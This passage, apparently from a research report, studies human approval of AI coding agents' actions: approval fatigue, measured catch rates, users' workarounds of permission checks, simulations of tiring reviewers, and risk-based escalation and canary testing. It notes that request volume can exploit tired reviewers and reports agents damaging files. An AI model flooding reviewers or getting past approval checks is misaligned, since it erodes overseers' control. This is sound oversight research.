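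But the adopters chose the mode, so they may already have differed from other users. People who run several long tasks at once have the most reason to turn off permission requests, and they would probably produce more pull requests in any mode. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared adopters with other users or with their own earlier output. The second comparison would remove lasting differences between people, but a new model or a busy phase of a project could still have raised adopters' output around when they switched.

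The 25% figure also depends on the comparison group. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If many users in the comparison group were working that way, they weren't waiting for approval either, and the 25% would understate the effect of removing the questions. Self-selection probably inflates the figure, and the two effects can't be separated using the published number alone. Anthropic could separate them by randomly assigning users to a mode. Failing that, it could compare output before and after August 2026, when it began moving whole plans to auto mode, since many of those users hadn't asked for the change.

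Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, but output rises by much less. In the single-agent example, extending the time between interruptions from six minutes to 54 raises the share of time the agent spends working from 86% to 98%, or about 15% more working time. The reviewer benefits most, and now has time to do other work or supervise many more agents.

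Even a real increase in pull requests may only move the delay to review. Someone usually has to approve a pull request before it becomes part of the project, and that takes longer than approving a command. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), an independent study, followed one company through a "2x" mandate for AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept pace by letting more pull requests bypass human reviewers, and the remaining reviewers did not work faster.

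The same can happen to any team that requires approval by default, leaving it with weaker oversight that nobody chose after weighing the risks. At this company, the study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality after the change. Pull requests that undo an earlier change grew 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. However, people undo only the mistakes they notice, and the study covers a single company.

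*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also describes AI-assisted developers producing work faster than people can review it, with tired reviewers checking superficially or not at all. It cites an earlier study in which AI adoption shifted developers' effort towards reviewing without making them more productive overall. If that is typical, some of the extra pull requests that Anthropic counts may still be waiting for someone to review them. Some developers see human review as the obstacle to faster work, and the software company StrongDM forbids human review of code in its instructions to agents. Others want a person to remain accountable at every step.

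### What human review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running customer-service agents in banking. The figure is often repeated as if it covered the whole cost of running any AI agent. Variable costs are those that rise with each run, so they exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20% to 25%. McKinsey bases its cost analysis on its experience with clients and gives no sample or method for these percentages. It notes that token costs are significant in tasks such as generating code, so oversight may account for a smaller share there.

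McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of runs when AI agents sign up new bank customers. If the same share applied to customer service, which McKinsey doesn't claim, one review would cost between 14 and 38 times as much as the tokens for a run. Halving the number of reviews would then save more than making the tokens free. McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler, instead of concentrating on cheaper models.

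## What does asking by default do to the people who supervise?

The calculations so far used a fixed catch rate for the reviewer, but people tend to pay less attention to a request when they have seen many like it, or when such requests have rarely mattered. A reviewer's fiftieth answer of the day may be less careful than the first. Asking more often by default can therefore lower the catch rate that the default depends on.

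### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a study of this effect in August 2026, when it was replacing most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automated reviewer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. In a test environment, they approved or refused the agent's commands as the requests came up. Once in each session, the software displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour.

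Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary users. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to find that people review badly. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many testers encountered one late in a session.

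The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. That would make the measured catch rate too low. But the rate could also be too high, because people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a programmer who has used an agent for months has answered far more than 50 requests. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

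The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may contain more of them, which could explain part of the fall.

Even taken at face value, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses. About 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early, before they had answered many requests, approved it. Asking people fewer questions might improve a catch rate that is between 5% and 17%, but reaching the 80% of the attentive reviewer in earlier examples would take something else.

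Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled their email, travel and purchases for a day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. The figure would have been 68% without one mild case, a call to the airport that 30 of the 34 approved. Technical expertise can't explain the high rate, because Yan excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. But the requests described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Players of the browser game described earlier caught about two threats in three.

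Catch rates evidently depend a great deal on the conditions, so a team can't simply borrow one of these figures for its own calculation.

### Four reasons for missing a dangerous request

Approval fatigue is a form of "alert fatigue", which any kind of warning can cause. At least four different causes can lead to the same careless click, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What should help |
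|---|---|---|
| Overload | The reviewer has more requests than time to read them | Fewer requests at once, or more reviewers |
| Habituation | The reviewer stops taking in requests that look like earlier ones | Requests that look different when more is at stake |
| Distrust | The reviewer reads the request but assumes it is another false alarm | A smaller share of needless requests |
| Rarity | The reviewer looks for danger but doesn't expect to find any | A larger share of dangerous requests, real or planted |

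### Overload

Much of the evidence on overload comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests. A doctor who dismisses a warning is like a user who approves a command, since both are clearing an interruption to continue working.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of overload and habituation. Their records covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years, and included about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, but clinicians who had more patient visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier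 one for the same patient rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%.

If this link is causal and holds over the whole range, extra reminders eventually reduce the total number a clinician accepts. A clinician who gets three per visit would accept each one about half as often as a clinician who gets one (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), but would still accept 1.47 times as many in total. At five per visit, the total would fall to 1.2 times as many. But the link may not be causal. The researchers adjusted for how many conditions each clinician's patients had, but patients who trigger many reminders may differ in other ways that leave the clinician less time.

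However, an influential earlier review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. Ancker and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders.

For a coding agent, repeated questions are probably the easiest part of the problem to fix. If a user has said to keep a branch, the agent can record the answer so that it doesn't ask about the same branch next week.

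### Habituation

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has encountered many times, and it can set in even when the reviewer has plenty of time. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* connects it to brain cells responding less to a repeated stimulus. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can also habituate to warnings they have never seen if those warnings look like familiar ones. This is a problem for coding agents because a request to delete a shared branch often looks like a request to list files. A user who has approved 40 listings may approve the deletion out of habit.

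The medical evidence on habituation is mixed. In one study cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to on-screen messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. But Ancker and colleagues found no such decline when they tracked six newly introduced reminders using data from 46 clinicians. People may keep responding to some repeated messages for a long time, although we can't tell from either result which ones.

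*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle AI agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is higher, since people may not notice the change in themselves or may not want to admit it.

The usual remedy is to change how the warning looks. In two laboratory experiments on mobile payments, *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that warnings made people take longer to decide, most of all when the risk was medium. The warnings had less effect when the risk was high, which is when someone reviewing an agent most needs to stop and think. People who take longer also don't necessarily make better decisions.

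### Distrust after false alarms

A reviewer who reads every request may still stop believing that any of them matters. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the "cry wolf" phenomenon. After frequent false alarms, operators trust an alarm system less, react more slowly and respond to fewer alarms. The false alarms occur because designers take a fail-safe approach, setting the alarm's threshold very low so that it misses as little as possible.

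A strong default for agents rests on the same reasoning and has the same side effect. If 1 unclassified deletion in 100 is harmful and the agent asks about all of them, 99 requests in 100 are false alarms. These requests are also less informative than most alarms, because an alarm shows that a sensor detected something unusual, while a request under a blanket default shows only that no rule covered the action. Users are therefore right to treat such a request as weak evidence of danger.

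Hospital staff sometimes respond to alarms by silencing them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and similar signs, covers 48 studies of alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and 4 a mixture. In some studies, staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient getting worse, and in others they switched the alarms off or avoided using them.

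It is less certain how distrust varies with the rate of false alarms. Bliss and Acton, among others, found in driving simulators that people responded better to collision warnings when the warnings were more reliable. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports more recent experiments that did not reproduce this link. False alarms seemed to reduce compliance, but drivers ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. Other simulator studies have also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. If people who review agents' requests behave like these drivers, removing a third of the needless requests may not improve how they treat the rest.

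### Rare dangers

Someone who takes every request seriously can still overlook a danger because it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) collected 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of the displays contained a target and searches in which about half did. Across a wide range of such tasks, making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. Researchers consistently find that people remain about as able to tell a target from a harmless item, but want more evidence before reporting one. According to a leading theory,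 they also give up searching sooner. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

Feedback seems to make this worse. In an experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues explain that if targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect nothing. Someone who supervises an agent gets particularly skewed feedback, because every harmless command they approve visibly works, while a harmful deletion may go unnoticed for months.

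*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Sixty people each searched about 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The participants received no feedback, so feedback can't be necessary for the effect in every task. If boredom is the main cause, breaks and varied work should help more than reminders to stay alert.

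Reading a command is different from searching a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Its direction is still worrying, because dangerous requests become rarer as agents improve, and asking about everything makes them an even smaller share of the requests a person sees.

Yan's experiment included a rough test of this last point. For a second group of 44 people, a model decided which of the 18 actions to ask about. It picked 10, including all seven that went too far, so 70% of this group's requests should have been refused, compared with 39% for the people who were asked about all 18. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven actions, no more than the people who answered all 18 requests. However, neither group had the long run of harmless requests that causes trouble in visual search, because there were so few requests and so many were bad.

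### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic takes the 3% rejection rate for permission requests, mentioned earlier, as a sign that many Claude Code users approve them by reflex. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

The contrast shows that users are willing to push back, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does. A user might reject a plan because it is too complicated or leaves out a feature, without seeing any danger in it. A single command often follows from a plan or instruction the user has already accepted, so there may be nothing left to object to.

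A high approval rate is also what one would expect from a careful reviewer when most requests are harmless. In the notation used for the threshold, where p is the probability that an action is harmful, r the catch rate and f the chance of refusing a harmless action,

rejection rate = pr + (1 − p)f

Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful and reviewers reject 2.2% of the harmless ones. An attentive reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful requests then rejects 3.0% of all requests, and an inattentive one who catches 13.6% rejects 2.3%. The attentive reviewer stops almost six times as many harmful requests, yet the two reviewers' approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. A perfect reviewer, who rejected all the harmful requests and no others, would approve 99% and so appear the least careful of the three if judged by approval rate alone.

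Doctors' responses to drug warnings show the same difficulty. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. Where experts checked these decisions, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share was at least 63.4% for drug allergy warnings, but between 14.3% and 57% for warnings about elderly patients. A hospital that knew only its override rate couldn't tell whether its doctors were right to dismiss the warnings.

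Measuring attention therefore requires cases where someone knows the right answer, so the tester study, despite its limits, is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

Surveys suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Among the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Skimming requests to list files and carefully reading requests to delete them would be a sensible use of limited time.

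A second survey is less reassuring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review, and 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. The overall rate was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%, against 67% for the others), so a team can't assume that people who review code carefully will also review approval requests carefully.

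Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warning people about incidents is unlikely to be enough, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were more careful with several of the riskiest types of action.

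Sometimes reviewers can't judge a request even when they pay attention, because it doesn't contain the information they need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a Python script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The user can't tell from that line which files the script will delete.

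### How people get around the questions

Users who tire of answering can also stop the agent from asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without approval. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed every command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python. A Python program can delete files and send data over the internet, so the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

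Others switch permission checks off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start that way. 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes anyone who clicked the button once for something harmless.

OpenAI describes the same behaviour among users of its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with restricted access, and must ask before acting outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report three responses to these requests for approval. Some users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Some write rules that are too broad. Inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python", and one user's settings gave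 standing permission to start a second copy of Codex with all its checks turned off. Others approve commands they don't fully understand.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that, in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have required a person's approval. At one minute each, reviewing those 720 would take 12 hours. An automated reviewer handled them instead and rejected seven. These are the company's own figures, and some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes, but so many requests with so few rejections help explain why people stop reading them.

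Such workarounds reduce the protection of a strong default. Suppose reviewers stop 80% of harmful actions when asked, but users bypass the questions in a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are spread evenly over sessions, the default stops only 60% of them. If reviewers stop 13.6% when asked, it stops about 10%. A default that asks less often could stop more harmful actions if nobody turns it off.

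Turning off the questions isn't always reckless. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, where it could do little damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without checks ran in a sandbox. But harm sometimes follows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

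Users may also forget blanket approvals they gave out of impatience. If someone clicks "always allow" during a tedious clean-up, the rule may cover riskier commands months later. Salerno and colleagues recommend that developers not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

When people set rules in advance, they mostly choose to be asked. The 35 people in the third group of Yan's experiment each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Once the simulated day began, they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and answered every request. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage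 points lower, even though they answered an average of only 11 requests instead of 18.

The result is tentative because Yan recruited part of this group later, when assignment was no longer random. But it suggests that people who get fewer requests may not review the remaining ones more carefully. Participants in all three groups also felt very much in control, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how much they catch.

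### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Supervising agents is tiring even for people who find them useful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work tended to be less satisfied with their jobs, although the correlation was moderate (0.34).

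Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond tiredness. A good supervisor needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and be willing to question it, and people keep these abilities by using them. An agent takes over the work that exercised them and leaves the person to watch and approve, so when something goes wrong, the supervisor is out of practice and has lost track of the situation. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in as systems become more capable.

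They add that training could make the decline self-reinforcing. Developers often use people's reactions to improve their models. If a tired user approves a plan because the summary sounds confident, the training process may count that approval as a success. Later models would then produce more summaries that are smooth and easy to skim, and users would examine them even less.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. The tester study supports a decline within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into chatbots and older kinds of automation, and on people's own accounts, as evidence for a lasting loss of skill. One of their examples is early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from reviewing commands. They present the training loop as a possibility and report no measurements of it.

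The argument undermines the idea that a team can add an approval step once and count on the same protection for years. But it isn't a reason to ask less often. A programmer loses skill by handing over the work, and would do so under a weaker default too. Someone who seldom hears from an agent may also grow complacent in a different way.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and its user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. They agree that clearer explanations and better logs help, but argue that these won't solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes attention that users are short of, and a persuasive one can make a user more likely to accept a mistake.

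Their remedies fall into six groups. The table applies one from each to a coding agent and adds the most obvious difficulty.

| Remedy | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user notes which branches should go before seeing the agent's list | Every question takes longer |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent presents a whole clean-up as one set of changes | A dangerous deletion can hide in a long list |
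| Monitoring of reviewers | The team checks whether people spend less time on reviews but approve just as much | Managers could use the data to judge employees |
| Training | Programmers regularly do some of the work without the agent | The team gives up some speed |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | A small team may have nobody to take over |
| Role design | Someone who gains nothing from the result approves it | That person may not know what the user meant |

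The monitoring group includes canaries, which are known errors that a team plants among the real requests to see whether reviewers catch them. Canaries also make dangerous requests more common, which might help reviewers notice them, but the results from visual search are discouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

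Canaries are more promising as a way to measure the catch rate. A team can copy the tester study's design by changing only the text of a request, so that approving it does no harm. If ten reviewers each saw one planted command a week, the team would have 50 results in five weeks, enough to estimate its catch rate to within about ten percentage points. That is too rough to detect a small decline, but it is easily enough to distinguish a team that catches 14% of dangerous commands from one that catches 80%.

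## How many uncertain cases should go to a person?

If a reviewer's catch rate never changed, a team could send the reviewer every action above the threshold worked out earlier. But if each request makes the reviewer a little less careful, whether to send an action depends on how many others the reviewer has to check.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan simulated this with the same 125 coding-agent actions used to measure disagreement about risk. An automated reviewer gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead unchecked, and the rest went to a simulated person. This person stops every harmful action for the first C requests. After that, their reliability (the chance of stopping a harmful action) falls by 0.02 with each request, down to a floor of 0.2:

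reliability at request n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

With C = 25, the person checks request 45 with a reliability of 0.6. Their reliability falls to 0.2 by request 65 and stays there.

Turan varied the threshold to change how many actions went to the person, and recorded the share of harmful actions that got through.

| Capacity (C) | Actions escalated at the best setting | Harmful actions let through at that setting | Harmful actions let through if everything is escalated |
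|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, asking about everything let through more harm than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions.

### Why harm falls and then rises

When the threshold is high, few actions go to the person and most of the harm goes unchecked. Lowering it helps at first, because the person is fresh and the actions with the highest scores are mostly harmful. As it falls further, the extra actions sent to the person are mostly harmless, and reviewing them tires the person before some of the harmful ones arrive.

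If harmful actions are spread evenly through the queue, then

harmful actions stopped = share of requests that are harmful × sum of the reliabilities over all requests

When C = 25, the best setting escalates 80 of the 125 actions, and the reliabilities for those 80 requests add up to 51.6. Escalating the other 45 adds only 9 to the sum, because the person checks each extra request with a reliability of 0.2. Turan counts 83 of the 125 actions as harmful. If 72 of the 80 riskiest were harmful (an invented figure), the person would stop about 46 of them. If all 125 were escalated, the harmful share would drop from 90% to 66%, and the person would stop only about 40, even though every harmful action would be sent for review.

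The formula also shows that fatigue alone doesn't cause the rise. If the risk scores were no better than chance, the harmful share would stay the same at every threshold. The sum of the reliabilities never falls, so each extra request would stop a little more harm. Asking about everything does worse only when the scores are better than chance and the extra requests lower the harmful share.

The order of the requests matters too. If the person sees the riskiest actions first, low-risk requests later in the queue can't affect those answers. A team that reviews a batch at the end of the day should therefore sort it by risk, but this isn't possible when each agent needs its answer straight away.

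In the simulation, the best settings send the reviewer far more requests than their capacity. With C = 10, the best setting sends 80. Nobody monitors or reviews the actions that go ahead without approval, so even a reviewer who stops only a fifth of the harm prevents more than no oversight would. If weaker oversight stopped or reversed more than a fifth of the harm, the best setting would be lower.

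Turan calls the curve a modelling result that a study of real reviewers should test. He assumed the rate of fatigue, and one author labelled all the actions. The actions were deliberately hard, and 52 of the 83 "harmful" ones only needed approval, such as discarding work the user hadn't yet uploaded. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary day's work. They are probably too low for real reviewers on the same actions, because the simulated person starts out perfect and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

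There is little evidence from real teams either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that, at fixed human capacity, reviewing every case means each one gets less scrutiny. But it doesn't measure review time or missed defects, and it calls the benefit of reviewing fewer cases "a design claim rather than a demonstrated result". High request volume can also be exploited, because a tired reviewer is more likely to approve a harmful action.

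### Earlier models of fatigue and capacity

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Most work on learning to defer assumes that a person's accuracy is constant. The paper's system, FALCON, works through a series of images and decides whether an AI model or a simulated expert should label each one. The expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Only the images the expert labels add to their fatigue. FALCON bases each decision on the image and on how many the expert has already labelled, so it can send a hard image to a fresh expert but leave a similar one to the model when the expert is tired. Its training penalises it for giving the expert too much or too little work.

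In two tests, FALCON was more accurate than four systems that ignore fatigue, when accuracy was averaged over every possible split of the work between model and expert. On a standard set of everyday images, with an expert whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images, FALCON averaged 71.7% and the best of the others 67.5%. With an expert who stayed above 80% throughout, FALCON averaged 79.7% and the best of the others 77.3%. Keeping track of fatigue therefore helped more when the expert tired quickly. In the second test, sharing the work between the model and the expert was no better than giving it all to one of the two.

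Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with a simulated expert, not real people. It still outperformed the alternatives when they gave the expert a decline measured in people reading breast X-rays, whose correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But in their model every case is equally tiring and nobody recovers during a session. A reviewer who has just read a long script probably needs a break more than one who has just approved a file listing.

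*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) ignores fatigue but limits how many cases each reviewer can take in a batch, such as a day's work. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns the whole batch at once.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more request. Ana has a 90% chance of judging a branch deletion correctly and an 85% chance of judging an encoded script correctly. Ben's chances are 80% and 30%. A system that assigns requests one by one gives Ana the deletion because she is better at it, which leaves Ben with the script. They then make 1.2 correct decisions on average. If Ben takes the deletion and Ana takes the script, the average is 1.65.

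Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts and a machine classifier. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but in one of the six scenarios it had no clear advantage over simpler methods.

### 200 uncertain cases and a capacity of 50

A team can apply both ideas without training a system. Suppose its agents produce 200 uncertain actions a day, and its one reviewer tires as in Turan's model, with C = 50. The actions fall into the four kinds below. All the figures are invented. As before, p is the probability of harm, H its size, r the catch rate of a fresh reviewer, and m the chance that weaker oversight would stop or reverse the harm. The last column is pH(r − m), the harm that one review prevents.

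| Kind of action | Number | p | H | r | m | Benefit of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to project files | 90 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Deletions on the shared server | 40 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Scripts the reviewer can't read | 30 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Messages to customers | 40 | 0.03 | 500 | 0.8 | 0 | 12 |

The next table compares six ways of choosing which actions go to the reviewer. It assumes that requests arrive in a mixed order, that fatigue reduces every catch rate in proportion, and that nobody checks an action again after approving it.

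| Which actions go to the reviewer | Requests | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 450 |
| The first 50 to arrive | 50 | 450 |
| The 50 most likely to be harmful | 50 | 25 |
| The 50 with the greatest expected harm (pH) | 50 | 710 |
| The 50 with the greatest benefit from review | 50 | 1,240 |
| Everything that is hard to undo | 110 | 1,100 |

Asking about all 200 prevents no more harm than answering the first 50 and letting the rest through. Ranking by probability does worst, because it uses the whole day's attention on file edits that the team could have undone. Ranking by expected harm is better, but 30 of its 50 requests are for scripts that the reviewer can't judge. Ranking by the benefit of review avoids both mistakes. For future work, Turan suggests a policy of this kind that also accounts for the reviewer's remaining attention.

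The team doesn't have to stop at exactly 50 messages. Asking about the other 30 would prevent about 155 more units of harm. If each request takes 5 units of time, as in the earlier examples, those 30 would take 150, so the net gain would be only about 5 units.

### Defaults by reversibility

Ranking by benefit requires a value of p for every action, which the team usually lacks. The rule in the last row of the table doesn't need one. It sends the deletions, scripts and messages to the reviewer and lets the file edits through. This prevents nearly 90% as much harm as the exact ranking but takes 110 requests instead of 50.

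Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, external, novel or low-confidence. Like the precautionary rule described earlier, most of these tests don't depend on the agent's own estimate of risk. But a mistake can only be reversed in practice if somebody notices it in time, and the value of 0.7 for file edits assumes that someone reads the changes.

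A team can also make more actions reversible. Suppose the shared server starts keeping deleted branches for 30 days, which raises m for deletions from 0.1 to 0.7. The expected harm from a day's deletions then falls from 1,440 to 480 without any human review. Reviewing all 40 deletions instead would reduce it to 320 but use most of the reviewer's capacity for the day.

### Fewer, larger decisions

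The agent can also save the reviewer's attention by asking about a whole plan at once. If the 40 deletions come from eight clean-ups of five branches each, the agent can submit eight plans, and the reviewer can check those and all 40 messages in 48 requests. This prevents 1,600 of harm if the reviewer reads each plan as carefully as five separate requests. If they skim the lists, they catch fewer harmful deletions, but plans are still better than the best selection of 50 single requests as long as they catch more than about 58% of them.

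Turan's model counts a plan as one request however long it is, so it would make plans look better than they are. Short plans are safer in this respect, and many systems already pause often enough to use them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before someone intervened.

Approving a plan should also authorise only the actions it lists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical system for controlling agents in which each approval covers one fully specified act. If the responsible person keeps approving the same kind of act, the system can propose a rule allowing it in future, which the person approves once. This would save many requests, but repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, so the team should check a sample of them before accepting such a rule.

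### When reviewers are overloaded

On some days there are more requests than any selection method can handle. Blycha and colleagues would set a limit on the escalation rate in advance and respond to a flood of requests by either narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Reid and colleagues would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Neither paper tests these measures. Requiring a second approver seems the riskiest, because it demands more attention from people when they have little to spare, and it helps only if the second approver isn't overloaded too.

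Narrowing loses some work, but it can prevent harm that review can't. In the example, reviewing all 30 unreadable scripts prevents 150 of harm even with a fresh reviewer, while not running them prevents 2,700. The team should block them if an average script is worth less than 90, or let the agent resubmit them in a form that a person can read.

### Measuring a default in use

These calculations depend on the catch rate and how fast it falls, which a team has to measure for itself. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The first three are easy to log but hard to interpret, since a reviewer who speeds up may be getting careless or more skilled. Reviewers' own assessments of their performance aren't much help either.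 *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent in which participants were confident while missing hidden defects.

Planted errors, the canaries described earlier, are more informative, and airports use them routinely. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots the item learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The paper also investigates whether planted targets help people find real ones that look different. The same question arises for people reviewing agents' actions, since practice on planted deletions may not make them better at noticing a leaked password.

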